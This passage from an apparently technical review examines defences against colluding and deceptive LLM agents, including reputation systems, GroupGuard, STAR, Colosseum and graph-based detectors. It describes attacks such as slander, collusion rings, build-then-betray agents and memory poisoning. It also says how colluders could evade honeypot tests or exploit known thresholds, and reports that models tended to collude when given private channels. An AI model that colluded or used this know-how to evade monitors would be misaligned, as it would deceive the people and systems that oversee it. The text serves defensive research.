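| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful | Detection depended on how clients chose partners |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone | Almost no honest agents flagged until slanderers approached half the population |
| Colluder | Right only for its partners | 1 for partners, 0 for everyone else | Detected only while colluders were a minority |
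| Camouflaged | Right for a set number of jobs, then always wrong | Truthful | 95% detected before the run ended |

The researchers report how well the system detected persistent liars as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that are guilty with the share of guilty agents that are flagged, and equals 1 only if both are 100%. When clients picked partners at random, F1 was 1.00. When they favoured higher-rated partners without excluding anyone, it was 0.94. When they refused partners below a minimum score and confidence, it fell to 0.07, because liars that received no work also received no new bad ratings.

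The results give detection rates for each rule but not the number of jobs that went wrong, so an F1 of 0.07 does not show that the liars did more damage. An agent that nobody hires cannot cheat anyone. The low figure still matters to a market that uses scores to expel liars or warn others about them. A client that chooses strictly by score protects itself, but it stops producing evidence about the agents it avoids, which other clients need.

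Forgetting old ratings also let camouflaged agents return. Once the system flagged one, clients that favoured high scores mostly avoided it. As its bad ratings decayed, clients gradually started using it again, and it failed more of them before the system flagged it again. A shorter half-life would speed up this cycle.

Both slander and collusion became unmanageable once dishonest raters neared or passed half the population. That threshold depends on random pairing, which makes a group's share of the ratings roughly equal to its share of the agents. In an open market, colluders choose whom to deal with. The translation agent in the earlier example received 12 of its 13 daily ratings from partners in a ring of only five members. Most of the ratings each agent receives must therefore be honest, and a tiny group can control that majority.

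Chard and colleagues also scored real agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active accounts. The accounts' average ratings had almost no correlation with their upvotes (0.03), which suggests that upvotes there are a poor guide to the quality of an agent's comments. A second model re-rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings largely agreed with the first model's, with a correlation of 0.85. Because a single model supplied the original ratings, this exercise did not test Cairn against dishonest raters.

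### Counting partners instead of jobs

One response to mutual endorsement is to give less weight to repeated dealings between the same parties. The trust calculation in the 2019 sensor paper discounts repeated successes within one group because they are not statistically independent evidence.

In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose such a rule for a blockchain on which agents hire and pay one another. Their reputation score would weight an agent's completed jobs by its number of distinct partners. The five translation agents could trade thousands of jobs, but each would still have only four partners. To add more, they would have to create new identities and lock up a minimum deposit for each one. Scores would also decay while an agent is idle, and the system would freeze the reputation of agents whose trading patterns look unnatural.

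Ruan and Zhang state that a fixed group of colluders could raise its score at most "log-linearly", but give no formula for checking this. They leave the size of the deposit and the strength of the diversity weighting to later work. The counters they list as inputs to the score cover completed, timed-out and disputed jobs, lost disputes and the time of last activity. None records the number of distinct partners, which the proposed rule needs.

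They did not test the rule. They used their prototype to measure payments, payment channels and the connection of existing software, and their simulations to study transaction speed. They describe the evidence for resistance to fake identities as analytical, and they concede that an attacker with enough capital could overcome it. If the system returns deposits when an identity closes, the attacker's only cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere.

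The rule would also penalise honest agents that serve a few regular clients. Most of the Ethereum transfers that Zhang and colleagues analysed were repeat payments between the same pairs of owners. If most of those payments were honest, repetition alone is weak evidence of collusion, and a strict limit would discard much of the genuine record.

### Discounting what other agents report

A client that relies only on its own experience avoids fake ratings but learns slowly. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to combine direct experience with ratings from others. Each agent in their system, RAPS, has a watchdog, a language model that marks every incoming message as acceptable or faulty. The agent keeps a decayed Beta score for each peer, with λ = 0.9. Higher scores indicate more faults, and the agent stops sending work to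 any peer that scores 0.7 or above.

The agent can also ask witnesses for their records of a peer. It applies a deviation test to each report, dividing the gap between the witness's average and the agent's current belief by their combined uncertainty. If the result reaches a set tolerance, the report fails. Otherwise, the agent multiplies the witness's counts by a discount factor and adds them to its own. It also records how often each witness fails the test to identify unreliable ones. Li and colleagues claim that testimony therefore cannot overwhelm first-hand evidence and that the method is "robust to reputation poisoning".

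The formulas do not guarantee this. Li and colleagues give no values for the discount or the tolerance, so suppose they are 0.1 and 2. A new client meets an agent that fails every job. From its own experience alone, the client would drop the agent after two jobs, when the fault score reaches 0.77. Suppose instead that the client also consults three colluding witnesses after every job, and each reports nine good outcomes and one bad. The client has little experience at first, so its uncertainty is wide and all three reports pass. The fault score is 0.38 after the first failed job and settles near 0.33, so the client never drops the agent.

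The discount fails here because the client adds the same reports again after every job. Each report contributes one unit of evidence after discounting, so three witnesses add three units for every unit of first-hand evidence. A witness could do more damage by claiming hundreds of past dealings, unless the client caps the counts it accepts.

The deviation test works much better for an experienced client. A client whose record shows nine faults in ten jobs would easily reject the same three reports. The protection is therefore weakest for newcomers, who need testimony most. The rule for admitting witnesses also appears to contain an error. A witness's trust rating rises each time it fails the deviation test, yet the rule admits witnesses whose rating is above a threshold, so as printed it would favour those with the worst records.

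Li and colleagues tested robustness against a different attack. They instructed some agents to give misleading answers to 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With two truthful agents and three misleading ones, RAPS answered 83.0% correctly, against 33.3% with its reputation component removed. With five of each, the figures were 86.3% and 53.6%. These large gains show that the watchdogs could recognise bad answers, at least on questions with a single correct option.

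No agent in that test lied as a witness. The published pseudocode has no step for collecting or merging testimony, so it is unclear whether the tested version used testimony at all. The claim about reputation poisoning remains untested, and the calculation above gives a case where the method would fail.

### Permissions that shrink as trust falls

Because a trust score can be wrong, a designer can make the permissions based on it easy to withdraw. Nipu and colleagues propose a controller that recalculates an agent's permissions at every step. It keeps five Beta scores for each agent, covering the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score decays, and failures lower it more than successes raise it.

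The controller combines the five into an overall score Φ that stays close to the lowest of them:

Φ = (Σ αᵢTᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p negative

Here Tᵢ is the score for one dimension and αᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. With equal weights and p = −6, the value used in the simulation, an agent with four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 has a Φ of only 0.26, compared with an ordinary average of 0.76. Before calculating Φ, the controller lowers the scores that depend on a failing one, so that unreliable claims also reduce trust in the agent's behaviour.

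Each permission has its own threshold. Reading a public file might require a Φ of 0.3, and making a payment 0.8. Some permissions also require minimum scores on particular dimensions. An agent whose score drops below a threshold loses that permission at the next step.

The main theorem concerns an agent that stays agreeable while its claims become unreliable. If its reliability score falls to δ or lower, Φ can be at most κδ, where κ is the smallest weight raised to the power 1/p. With equal weights and p = −6, κ is about 1.3. If the agent's claims are right only 30% of the time and failures count triple, its reliability score settles at about 0.13. Φ then cannot exceed about 0.16, so the agent loses every permission with a higher threshold, however well it behaves otherwise.

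The proof is sound but shows less than it may seem to. Any average that stays close to its lowest component must fall when one component falls, so the bound would hold even without the adjustment for dependent scores, which Nipu and colleagues present as central to the design. The difficulty lies in their assumptions that each dimension has a check that produces a noisy but informative signal, that the designer knows which dimensions depend on which, and that whoever deploys the system sets sensible thresholds. An attacker whose false claims pass the reliability check keeps a high score, and the theorem gives no protection in that case. It also doesn't limit what an agent can do between its betrayal and the first failed checks.

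The simulation followed one scripted agent over 400 runs. All five of the agent's reliabilities were around 0.9 until step 80, when the reliability of its claims fell to 0.3 while its behaviour stayed good. The controller withdrew a permission with a threshold of 0.55 after 3.1 steps on average.

That speed probably put honest agents at risk of losing permission too. With the published settings, the reliability score starts near 0.75 and takes about ten steps to fall to 0.55 by itself. The overall score crossed the threshold in about three steps, so it must already have been close to it before the betrayal. A few ordinary mistakes could therefore have led an honest agent to lose the same permission. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often permission was wrongly withdrawn, so the simulation does not show whether the threshold separates honest agents from compromised ones.

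They also say the controller resolves the paradox Xu and colleagues described, in which agents disclose more to those they trust. But their simulation included no language models, and they did not measure disclosure. An agent that is reliable on all five dimensions still gains wide permissions, which is what a build-then-betray attacker works towards.

### What scripted attackers can show

A scripted attacker follows fixed rules, such as answering correctly for the first 50 jobs and wrongly after that. This makes a simulation easy to repeat, and researchers know exactly which agents are attackers. They can also vary one setting at a time to find where a defence fails, as Chard and colleagues did by increasing the number of slanderers.

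Failures in such tests are more informative than successes, because a cleverer attacker can use any method that works for a crude one. Cairn's collapse under a slandering majority is therefore strong evidence of a real limit. Its 95% detection of camouflaged agents applies only to agents that turn bad once and never do good work again. *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019) compared several scoring rules against participants that mixed good and bad conduct at random. The Beta score was among those that failed, and it had already failed against two simpler attacks.

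None of the scripted agents in the Cairn and Trust-Gated Capability Control simulations looked for the best way to exploit the formula it faced. An attacker that knows λ and the threshold can calculate how often it can cheat without crossing the threshold, and colluders that know a rule can choose their partners and time their ratings to exploit it. Researchers could test each scoring rule against such attackers by having a program search for the most effective attack on it.

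Even that search would leave out conversation. Simulated raters in Cairn use a fixed rule to turn outcomes into numbers, whereas a language model has to judge whether a translation is good or a complaint is credible. A colluder can try to influence that judgement with a confident explanation or a hidden instruction. Measuring how often this works requires experiments in which language models act as both raters and colluders.

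## Experiments on colluding groups in small agent teams

In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study teams of five language-model agents that have to agree on an answer. Two agents in each team secretly collude. Reputations do not carry over from one question to the next, so the colluders cannot build up a good record first. Instead, they distort their standing within a single discussion, where endorsements are ordinary messages of support.

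### How two agents mislead a team of five

The agents discuss a general-knowledge question for up to three rounds. A coordinator frames the problem, an expert adds detail, a summariser proposes an answer, an evaluator looks for flaws and a decision maker chooses. Two of the agents also receive a secret instruction that names their accomplice. These two can read only the public conversation and can influence the others only through what they write.

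In a false consensus attack, the colluders promote a particular wrong answer by endorsing each other. They add a new reason each time so that their agreement looks independent, and they announce early that the team has nearly agreed. In targeted suppression, they pick one honest agent and challenge it in every round, whether or not it is right, while supporting everyone else. In group exclusion, they endorse each other and dispute everything outsiders propose.

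Tao and colleagues compared these strategies with two attacks in which the same number of malicious agents acted separately. They used 100 questions from each of five datasets: MMLU, three collections of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP) and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
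|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false claims, uncoordinated | 31.6% | 32.4% | 47.4% |
| Disruptive personalities, uncoordinated | 28.0% | 32.8% | 26.8% |
| False consensus | 46.4% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8% | 50.6% | 47.8% |
| Group exclusion | 43.8% | 43.8% | 54.4% |

The best group attack beat the stronger uncoordinated one by 15 points on DeepSeek, 19 on Qwen3-32B and 7 on Qwen3-235B, but targeted suppression gained only 0.4 points on Qwen3-235B. The comparison leaves out how often teams answer wrongly when there is no attack. That rate was probably low for DeepSeek, because its teams answered 94.2% of questions correctly after the defence removed the colluders, and the researchers describe this accuracy as close to the original level.

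A further experiment varied which agents could communicate with each other. Tao and colleagues conclude that attacks work best when every agent can communicate with every other, with success rates of up to 57.2%. However, all 15 figures for that arrangement equal 100 minus the DeepSeek figures in the main results, so one set must be failure rates. If the main results are right, fully connected teams were no more vulnerable than the rest.

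### Turning a conversation into clusters

GroupGuard first builds an interaction graph. A language model acting as auditor reads each message and labels it as support, questioning or information. The labels become links between agents, weighted by how intense the interaction was. The auditor then keeps only the support links and searches them for overlapping communities, using Palla and colleagues' 2005 method. This method starts from cliques of k agents and merges two cliques if they share all but one member. With k = 3, it starts from triangles and joins those that have two agents in common.

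Each community C receives a loyalty score, which measures how strongly its members support one another:

loyalty(C) = total weight of support links inside C / (|C| × (|C| − 1))

Here |C| is the number of members, so the denominator is the number of possible links between them, counting both directions. Suppose agents A and B collude. A endorses B three times, B endorses A twice, and each message has a weight of 1. The pair's loyalty is (3 + 2)/(2 × 1) = 2.5.

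The aggression score measures hostility in a similar way, dividing the total weight of questioning links from members to outsiders by the number of possible member-outsider pairs. If A and B together challenge agent C four times and never challenge D or E, their aggression score is 4/(2 × 3) = 0.67. The dispersion score is the share of outsiders the group has challenged at least once, here 1/3.

The suspicion score for false consensus is the average of loyalty and aggression, which is 1.58 for this pair. The score for group exclusion is the average of loyalty and dispersion, which is 1.42. Colluders who challenged all three outsiders would have a dispersion of 1. The formulas allow unequal weights, but Tao and colleagues use equal ones by default.

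Honest agents can produce the same scores as colluding ones. If D and E have both solved the problem, they may endorse each other five times and challenge A four times because A is wrong. Their suspicion score for false consensus would also be 1.58. The graph records who agreed with whom but not why, so it can't distinguish this pair from the colluding pair.

### What clustering can mean for a group of two

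With k = 3, the smallest community has three members, so the method cannot find the two colluding agents, A and B, by themselves. It can find them only as part of a triangle with an honest agent that has support links to both, which makes that agent a suspect too. With k = 2, every support link counts as a clique, and the method merges all agents connected by any chain of support. A and B then form a separate community only if no honest agent exchanges support with either of them. Tao and colleagues do not report which k they used or the suspicion score at which the auditor flags a community.

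Merging also weakens the signal. If agent E endorses A once and joins the community, the community's loyalty falls from 2.5 to (3 + 2 + 1)/(3 × 2) = 1. In targeted suppression, the colluders are likely to create such links because they are instructed to support everyone except the victim.

GroupGuard has a separate test for targeted suppression, which looks for a victim. An agent counts as one if it meets three conditions:

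- The challenges it receives exceed the team's average by more than two standard deviations.
- The share of incoming messages that support it drops sharply, by more than 0.2 at the default setting.
- The challenges come from a concentrated set of attackers, measured by an entropy below 0.6.

No agent in a team of five can meet the first condition. Suppose one agent receives eight challenges and the other four receive none. The average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so the threshold is 1.6 + 2 × 3.2 = 8, which the victim reaches but does not exceed. No other distribution among five agents puts one of them more than two standard deviations above the average. Tao and colleagues also tried thresholds of three and four standard deviations and found almost the same accuracy. If they used the default team of five, the victim test could not have contributed to the results.

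The entropy condition has a different problem in that a lone critic meets this test for coordination, but two colluders that split the challenges evenly do not. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is attacker i's share of the challenges, and the upper limit is 0.6. Entropy is zero if one agent makes all the challenges and ln 2, or about 0.69, if two agents make half each. Any suppressors that GroupGuard caught in these teams must have triggered one of its other scores, or the software must differ from the published rules.

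### Honeypot questions and pruning

Agents flagged by the auditor then take a honeypot test, in which they say how they would behave in an invented situation. In a typical question, a colleague criticises the agent's work. The four possible responses range from thanking the colleague to organising allies against the criticism, with higher scores for more hostile responses.

A language model writes candidate questions, and a search procedure looks for those that best separate known attackers from honest agents in simulation, measured by the attackers' average score minus the honest agents' average score. When GroupGuard classifies an agent as malicious, it permanently removes all that agent's outgoing links. The agent can still receive messages, but the others no longer see what it writes.

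The auditor alone was 63.4% accurate against false consensus on DeepSeek, and adding the honeypots raised accuracy to 83.2%. Tao and colleagues do not define accuracy. If it means the share of agents labelled correctly, the auditor alone was barely better than a detector that never flagged anyone, which would score 60% because three of the five agents are honest.

The honeypots test only agents that the auditor has already flagged, so they can clear honest suspects but cannot find colluders the auditor missed. With both layers, GroupGuard caught about 89% of the colluders in false consensus attacks, so the auditor must have flagged at least that many before the honeypots ran. The auditor's accuracy was only 63.4%, which means it would also have had to flag more than half of the honest agents. This calculation assumes that both sets of results describe the same set-up, but it is consistent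 with the difficulty of isolating two agents in a team of five.

The defence therefore depends mainly on the honeypots, which may be easy to evade. The colluders had no instructions about such questions, and an answer that involves organising allies closely resembles the strategy they had been told to follow. An attacker could add a line to the secret instruction telling agents to respond politely to hypothetical criticism. Tao and colleagues did not test this, although they acknowledge that real attackers may imitate honest behaviour.

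### How accurate GroupGuard was

The researchers compared GroupGuard with AutoDefense and G-Safeguard. AutoDefense uses several language models to analyse the intentions behind a message, while G-Safeguard trains a neural network to find anomalies in the interaction graph. The table shows average detection accuracy over the five datasets.

| Attack and model | AutoDefense | G-Safeguard | GroupGuard | GroupGuard minus G-Safeguard |
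|---|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.8% | 82.4% | 83.2% | +0.8 |
| False consensus, Qwen3-32B | 66.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% | +1.0 |
| False consensus, Qwen3-235B | 67.4% | 72.1% | 71.2% | −0.9 |
| Targeted suppression, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.4% | +0.3 |
| Targeted suppression, Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 73.7% | 75.8% | +2.1 |
| Targeted suppression, Qwen3-235B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
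| Group exclusion, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.9% | 86.0% | 88.0% | +2.0 |
| Group exclusion, Qwen3-32B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| Group exclusion, Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 83.0% | 85.4% | +2.4 |

GroupGuard's average accuracy was 4 to 22 points higher than AutoDefense's in all nine comparisons, and it used about 40% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Its average lead over G-Safeguard was only one point. Each figure is based on 500 questions, so chance could easily produce gaps of that size, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. G-Safeguard was more accurate in 16 of the 45 combinations of attack, model and dataset. The better argument for GroupGuard is that it needs no labelled examples of attacks to train on, though its honeypots still need simulated attackers.

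### Why the share of colluders matters

Colluders made up 40% of each team in the main experiments. The share cannot be smaller in a team of five, because collusion takes at least two agents. In an open market the share could be far lower, and most of the flagged agents may then be honest, as in the example of 20 colluders among 1,000 agents.

The table shows how the share affects a detector that catches 90% of colluders and wrongly flags 10% of honest agents, again in a market of 1,000 agents.

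| Share of agents that collude | Colluders flagged | Honest agents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 86% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

If 1% of agents collude, 90% of the detector's flags can be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one honest agent in 1,000.

GroupGuard's results are close to this detector's. Depending on the attack and dataset, GroupGuard caught between 75% and 98% of colluders, and between 71% and 90% of the agents it flagged were colluding. Tao and colleagues describe this precision as high enough to ensure that the system does not often mistake honest agents for attackers. But with 40% of agents colluding, the figures imply that it flagged between 7% and 20% of honest agents, with an average of about 13%. These rates are approximate because the published precision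 and recall do not quite match the published accuracy. At 13%, if errors were independent, GroupGuard would silence at least one of the three honest agents in about a third of discussions.

A market could use flags to decide whom to investigate. If 1% of agents collude, adding a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of flagged agents who are actually colluding from 8% to 45%, and adding a third check would raise it to 88%. These gains require the checks to make independent errors, but an honest, argumentative agent might fail all three for the same reason.

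The researchers also tested teams of 10 and 20 agents, but they do not say how many agents colluded, so the results do not show how well GroupGuard works when colluders are rarer. For teams of 20, they report accuracies with GroupGuard of 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%. These are identical to DeepSeek's detection accuracies in teams of five, so the evidence that the method works in larger groups is doubtful.

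### Correcting false sentences

A defence can also check what agents say without first identifying the colluders. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, STAR. The researchers tested it on teams of the same size, again with two malicious agents and three rounds of discussion, but these teams decided by majority vote. They used 400 questions each from MMLU, CSQA (common sense) and LogiQA (logic).

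They also designed a more flexible attack. Before each message, a colluder judges whether its partner's latest argument is persuasive. If it is, the colluder endorses it; otherwise, the colluder makes a new argument for the same wrong answer.

Averaged over three models and three datasets, this attack succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% for attackers that did not coordinate and 64.2% for GroupGuard's group attack, which Luo and colleagues ran for comparison. Coordination added much less here than in most of the original GroupGuard tests. One likely reason is that the uncoordinated attackers all argued for the same wrong answer. They already held two of the five votes, so they needed to persuade only one honest agent to get a majority. The model mattered much more than the style of attack. The flexible attack succeeded about 40% of the time against Qwen-Plus and about 80% against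 the weaker GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

STAR uses a language model to label each sentence of a message as true or false, give its confidence, and correct any false sentences. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for its false sentences. In one example, a colluder claims that a heavy metal band needs electricity at a stadium because the building needs it, when the right answer is the concert. The model labels the first two sentences of the message true and the third false, with a confidence of 0.4. This puts the suspicion score above the limit of 0.3, so STAR corrects the message before other agents read it and excludes the colluder from the final vote.

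The table shows how much each part contributed against the flexible attack. Each figure is the average share of questions the team answered correctly.

| Defence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Excluding suspects from the vote only | 42.5% |
| Correcting messages only | 62.7% |
| Both (STAR) | 69.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 59.3% |

Correcting claims helped much more than excluding the agents that made them. Correction suits small teams, where agents discuss facts and wrongly excluding one agent removes a large part of the group. However, the benefit depends on how well the checker knows the subject. A checker that can correct false sentences is in effect helping to answer the question, so some of the improvement may come from adding another competent problem-solver. Luo and colleagues did not test STAR on teams without attackers. On LogiQA, where knowing facts helps less, STAR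 with GPT-5-Nano scored 41.0% against the flexible attack, while G-Safeguard scored 52.0%.

STAR identified more than 70% of malicious agents throughout, a measure the researchers call detection accuracy. They give no false positive rate. With a limit of 0.3, one false sentence can be enough to flag an agent as malicious, so honest agents that make a mistake or repeat a colluder's claim are at risk of being flagged. STAR also roughly doubled the tokens used per question. Luo and colleagues did not run GroupGuard's defence, so their results do not show whether it works better than STAR.

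### Measuring collusion by the loss it causes

GroupGuard and STAR judge agents by their messages. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measures what agents do. It gives teams tasks with a calculable joint score, such as assigning software tickets to engineers, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents talk first, and then each commits to an action.

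If the best allocation of tickets scores 40 and the team scores 34, the team's regret is the shortfall of 6. A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices leave the joint score at least Δ below that of the intended outcome. This definition alone would also count a group that made honest mistakes, so in practice the researchers compare each team with the same team without collusion.

Colosseum also measures who bears the loss. An agent's individual regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. Coalition advantage is the average regret of outsiders minus the average regret of members. If two colluders could have gained 0 and 1 more, and four outsiders 2, 3, 1 and 2, the average regrets are 0.5 and 2. The coalition advantage is then 1.5. This calculation requires knowing who belongs to the coalition, so Colosseum can measure the harm done by a suspected group but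 cannot find one.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared them with teams that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models on ten problem instances each. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment found no reliable effect on actions.

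The researchers nevertheless describe most of the models as showing a propensity to collude. They base this partly on 11 of the 19 having a higher coalition advantage with the channel, which is close to what coin flips would produce. The higher ratings are also ambiguous. In one conversation they cite, the two agents divide up the tasks to avoid duplication, which is what a cooperative team should do. The private channel also gave the pair both secrecy and more opportunity to communicate, and the design cannot separate the effects of the two.

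There was some evidence of an effect on actions in one model, GPT-4.1-mini. Across 50 problem instances, the channel increased the model's coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because its first result had been high, and they rightly call the finding exploratory.

When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their combined reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Even then, models whose conversations looked more collusive did not reliably gain more from their actions. Some agents agreed on a plan but then failed to choose the actions that would have benefited them. A detector that clusters supportive messages could flag such agents while missing a pair that says little but takes the best tasks.

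The damage a coalition could do also depended on its members' roles in the team. In the hospital task, some colluders were told to harm the team even at their own expense. The team's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 when the coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies, and was between 0.07 and 0.20 when it contained only ordinary departments. Honest teams had regret below 0.1. Limiting how much any one agent controls would therefore reduce the damage even if nobody detected the coalition.

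Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. In one, a language model read the private channel and posted a report on the public board whenever agents secretly coordinated. Over 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, this cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, which would include the harmless conversation above. The researchers do not report how often it flagged honest pairs.

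The other defence dealt with colluders who falsely claimed that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. When agents could see a tamper-proof record of that colleague's calendar, the share that believed the claim fell from 8 in 40 to none in 40, although the colluders sent about as many false messages as before. This defence works only for claims that a trusted record can settle, and the quality of a translation is harder to verify than a colleague's calendar.

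## Experiments on detectors trained on messages and interaction graphs

GroupGuard and STAR use a large language model to judge what agents have written. Another approach is to train a detector in advance and run it alongside the agents. Five detectors published in 2025 show the main designs. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard are graph neural networks, which combine an agent's messages with its position in the interaction graph. SentinelNet and A-Trust score each message individually.

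### How a graph neural network flags an agent

First, a text-encoding model turns each message into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose five agents discuss a question and can all read one another's messages. Three honest agents argue for the same answer, and the encoder gives each of their messages the vector (1, 0). Two dishonest agents argue for a different answer, and their messages get (0, 1).

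The second step mixes each agent's vector with those of its neighbours. A simple rule gives equal weight to the agent's own vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors. Each honest agent then has (0.75, 0.25), and each dishonest agent has (0.375, 0.625). A real network learns these weights during training and can repeat the step so that information travels further through the graph.

In the third step, the detector scores each agent, for example by its distance from the team's average of (0.6, 0.4). The two dishonest agents are 0.32 away and the three honest ones are 0.21 away, so the dishonest agents stand out. If three of the five agents were dishonest, the distances would be swapped and the detector would flag the two honest agents.

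Once the detector flags an agent, the system cuts the agent's links so that its messages no longer reach the others. The procedure relies on lies having different vectors from honest messages, which is not guaranteed. For example, two sentences that name different cities as a country's capital usually get similar vectors.

### G-Safeguard and labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains its network on discussions in which the attackers are known. The network represents each agent and each link between agents as a vector, and the link vectors are built from the messages sent along those links. For each agent, the network outputs a probability that it is compromised, and training adjusts the network so that these probabilities match the labels.

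The training data covers three types of attack. In prompt attacks, some agents have instructions to spread misinformation about a question. In tool attacks, an agent's external tools lead it to do something harmful, such as stealing data. In memory attacks, the researchers insert false records into an agent's memory. They generated all the training discussions with GPT-4o-mini and tested the detector on teams running five models.

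The attack success rate here is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly, so it measures how far an attack has spread, not whether the team's final answer is wrong. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 agents answered common-sense questions in a star-shaped network, where a central agent links the others. Without a defence, the rate rose from 25% to 74% after three rounds. G-Safeguard prevented almost all of this spread, keeping the rate to 29%.

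The benefit was much smaller on GSM8K's mathematical problems, because the attacks rarely spread there even without a defence. In tool attacks on Claude-3.5-haiku, the rate was 3 to 8 points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. Wang and colleagues do not explain this exception to their claim that the detector generalises across models.

A detector trained on teams of eight agents worked on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. At 80 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds fell from 22.8% to 2.2%. The weakest result was at 65 agents, where it fell from 50.8% to 11.5%.

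### Training without examples of attacks

A new market has no labelled attacks to learn from, and attackers can change their methods. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its network only on discussions between honest agents. It creates artificial attackers by adding noise to some agents' vectors, in a random direction and at 0.8 times the length of the original vector. The network then learns to place honest agents close together and the artificial attackers far from them.

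BlindGuard combines each agent's own vector with the average for its neighbours and the average for the whole team. The team average is meant to expose a group whose members agree with one another but not with the rest of the team. An agent gets a high anomaly score if its combined vector is unlike those of the other agents. The system flags the three agents with the highest scores.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also train on honest discussions. Their detector, XG-Guard, makes one vector for each agent's whole message and one for each token, so that a short harmful phrase is not lost in a long harmless reply. At both levels, it measures each agent's distance from the discussion's theme, which is the average over all agents. During training, it learns to match agents to the theme of their own discussion rather than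 another's.

The final score combines the two levels:

score = sentence score + covariance × token score

The covariance is positive if the two levels tend to rank the agents in the same order and negative if they tend to rank them in opposite orders. Its sign matters because a few unusual tokens can distort the token-level average. In tool attacks, replacing the rule with a simple average lowered detection from almost perfect to slightly worse than guessing. But the rule follows the sentence level when the two levels disagree. If an attacker's message looks normal as a whole while its tokens look suspicious, a negative covariance makes the token evidence count in the attacker's favour.

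Pan and colleagues ran all three graph detectors on the same six datasets and four network shapes. They report AUC, which normally means the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen honest agent. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the 24 combinations, AUC was 98.6% for G-Safeguard, 95.5% for XG-Guard and 78.2% for BlindGuard. XG-Guard therefore came close to G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks. XG-Guard's lowest result was 87.1%, although Pan and colleagues write in the paper's text that it exceeded 90% in every setting.

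BlindGuard did worst on the mathematical problems, where its AUC was between 56% and 74%. XG-Guard scored at least 97% on the same problems. BlindGuard's scores may be lower because a wrong calculation can closely resemble a correct one when the encoder compresses it into a single vector.

XG-Guard's explanations also help a person decide whether a flag is justified. The system highlights the tokens that contributed most to the flag, such as those in a demand that a claim "should be accepted as accurate". It sometimes highlights punctuation marks too.

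Both detectors relied on some knowledge of the attacks. Each flagged exactly three agents, the number compromised in the tests. A market that adopted either detector would need another way to decide how many agents to flag. Pan and colleagues also used different training settings for different attack datasets, and choosing such settings well usually takes some labelled examples.

### Credit scores in SentinelNet

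*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives every agent its own detector instead of relying on a central one. Feng and Pan trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, to give higher credit scores to messages that appear more accurate and better argued. This credit score is a trust score based on the current discussion, not on other agents' ratings.

The training data consists of more than 100,000 pairs from simulated debates. Each pair contains a good answer and a misleading answer to the same question, along with a summary of the discussion so far and a reference answer. The detector learns by comparing the two. If R is the credit score, the loss for one pair is

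−ln σ(R(good) − R(misleading))

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the good answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, which pushes good answers above misleading ones.

A second term compares the good answer with the reference answer, which Feng and Pan say keeps good answers aligned with the facts. As printed, however, the term keeps falling as the good answer outscores the reference by more, so it pushes the two scores apart once the good answer is ahead.

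In each round, a protected agent scores all the messages and blocks the senders of the k lowest-scoring ones. The block lasts for the rest of the debate, but other agents can still read the blocked senders' messages unless their own detectors block those senders too. Because the rule depends on rank, it blocks k agents even if everyone is honest and every message is good.

Feng and Pan trained the detector on teams of five with one or two attackers and tested it on teams of eight with three attackers. Across six sets of questions, its accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 92.1%. It missed 9–14% of attackers and wrongly flagged 8–13% of honest agents. These results are good but fall short of the abstract's claim of detection "close to 100% within two debate rounds".

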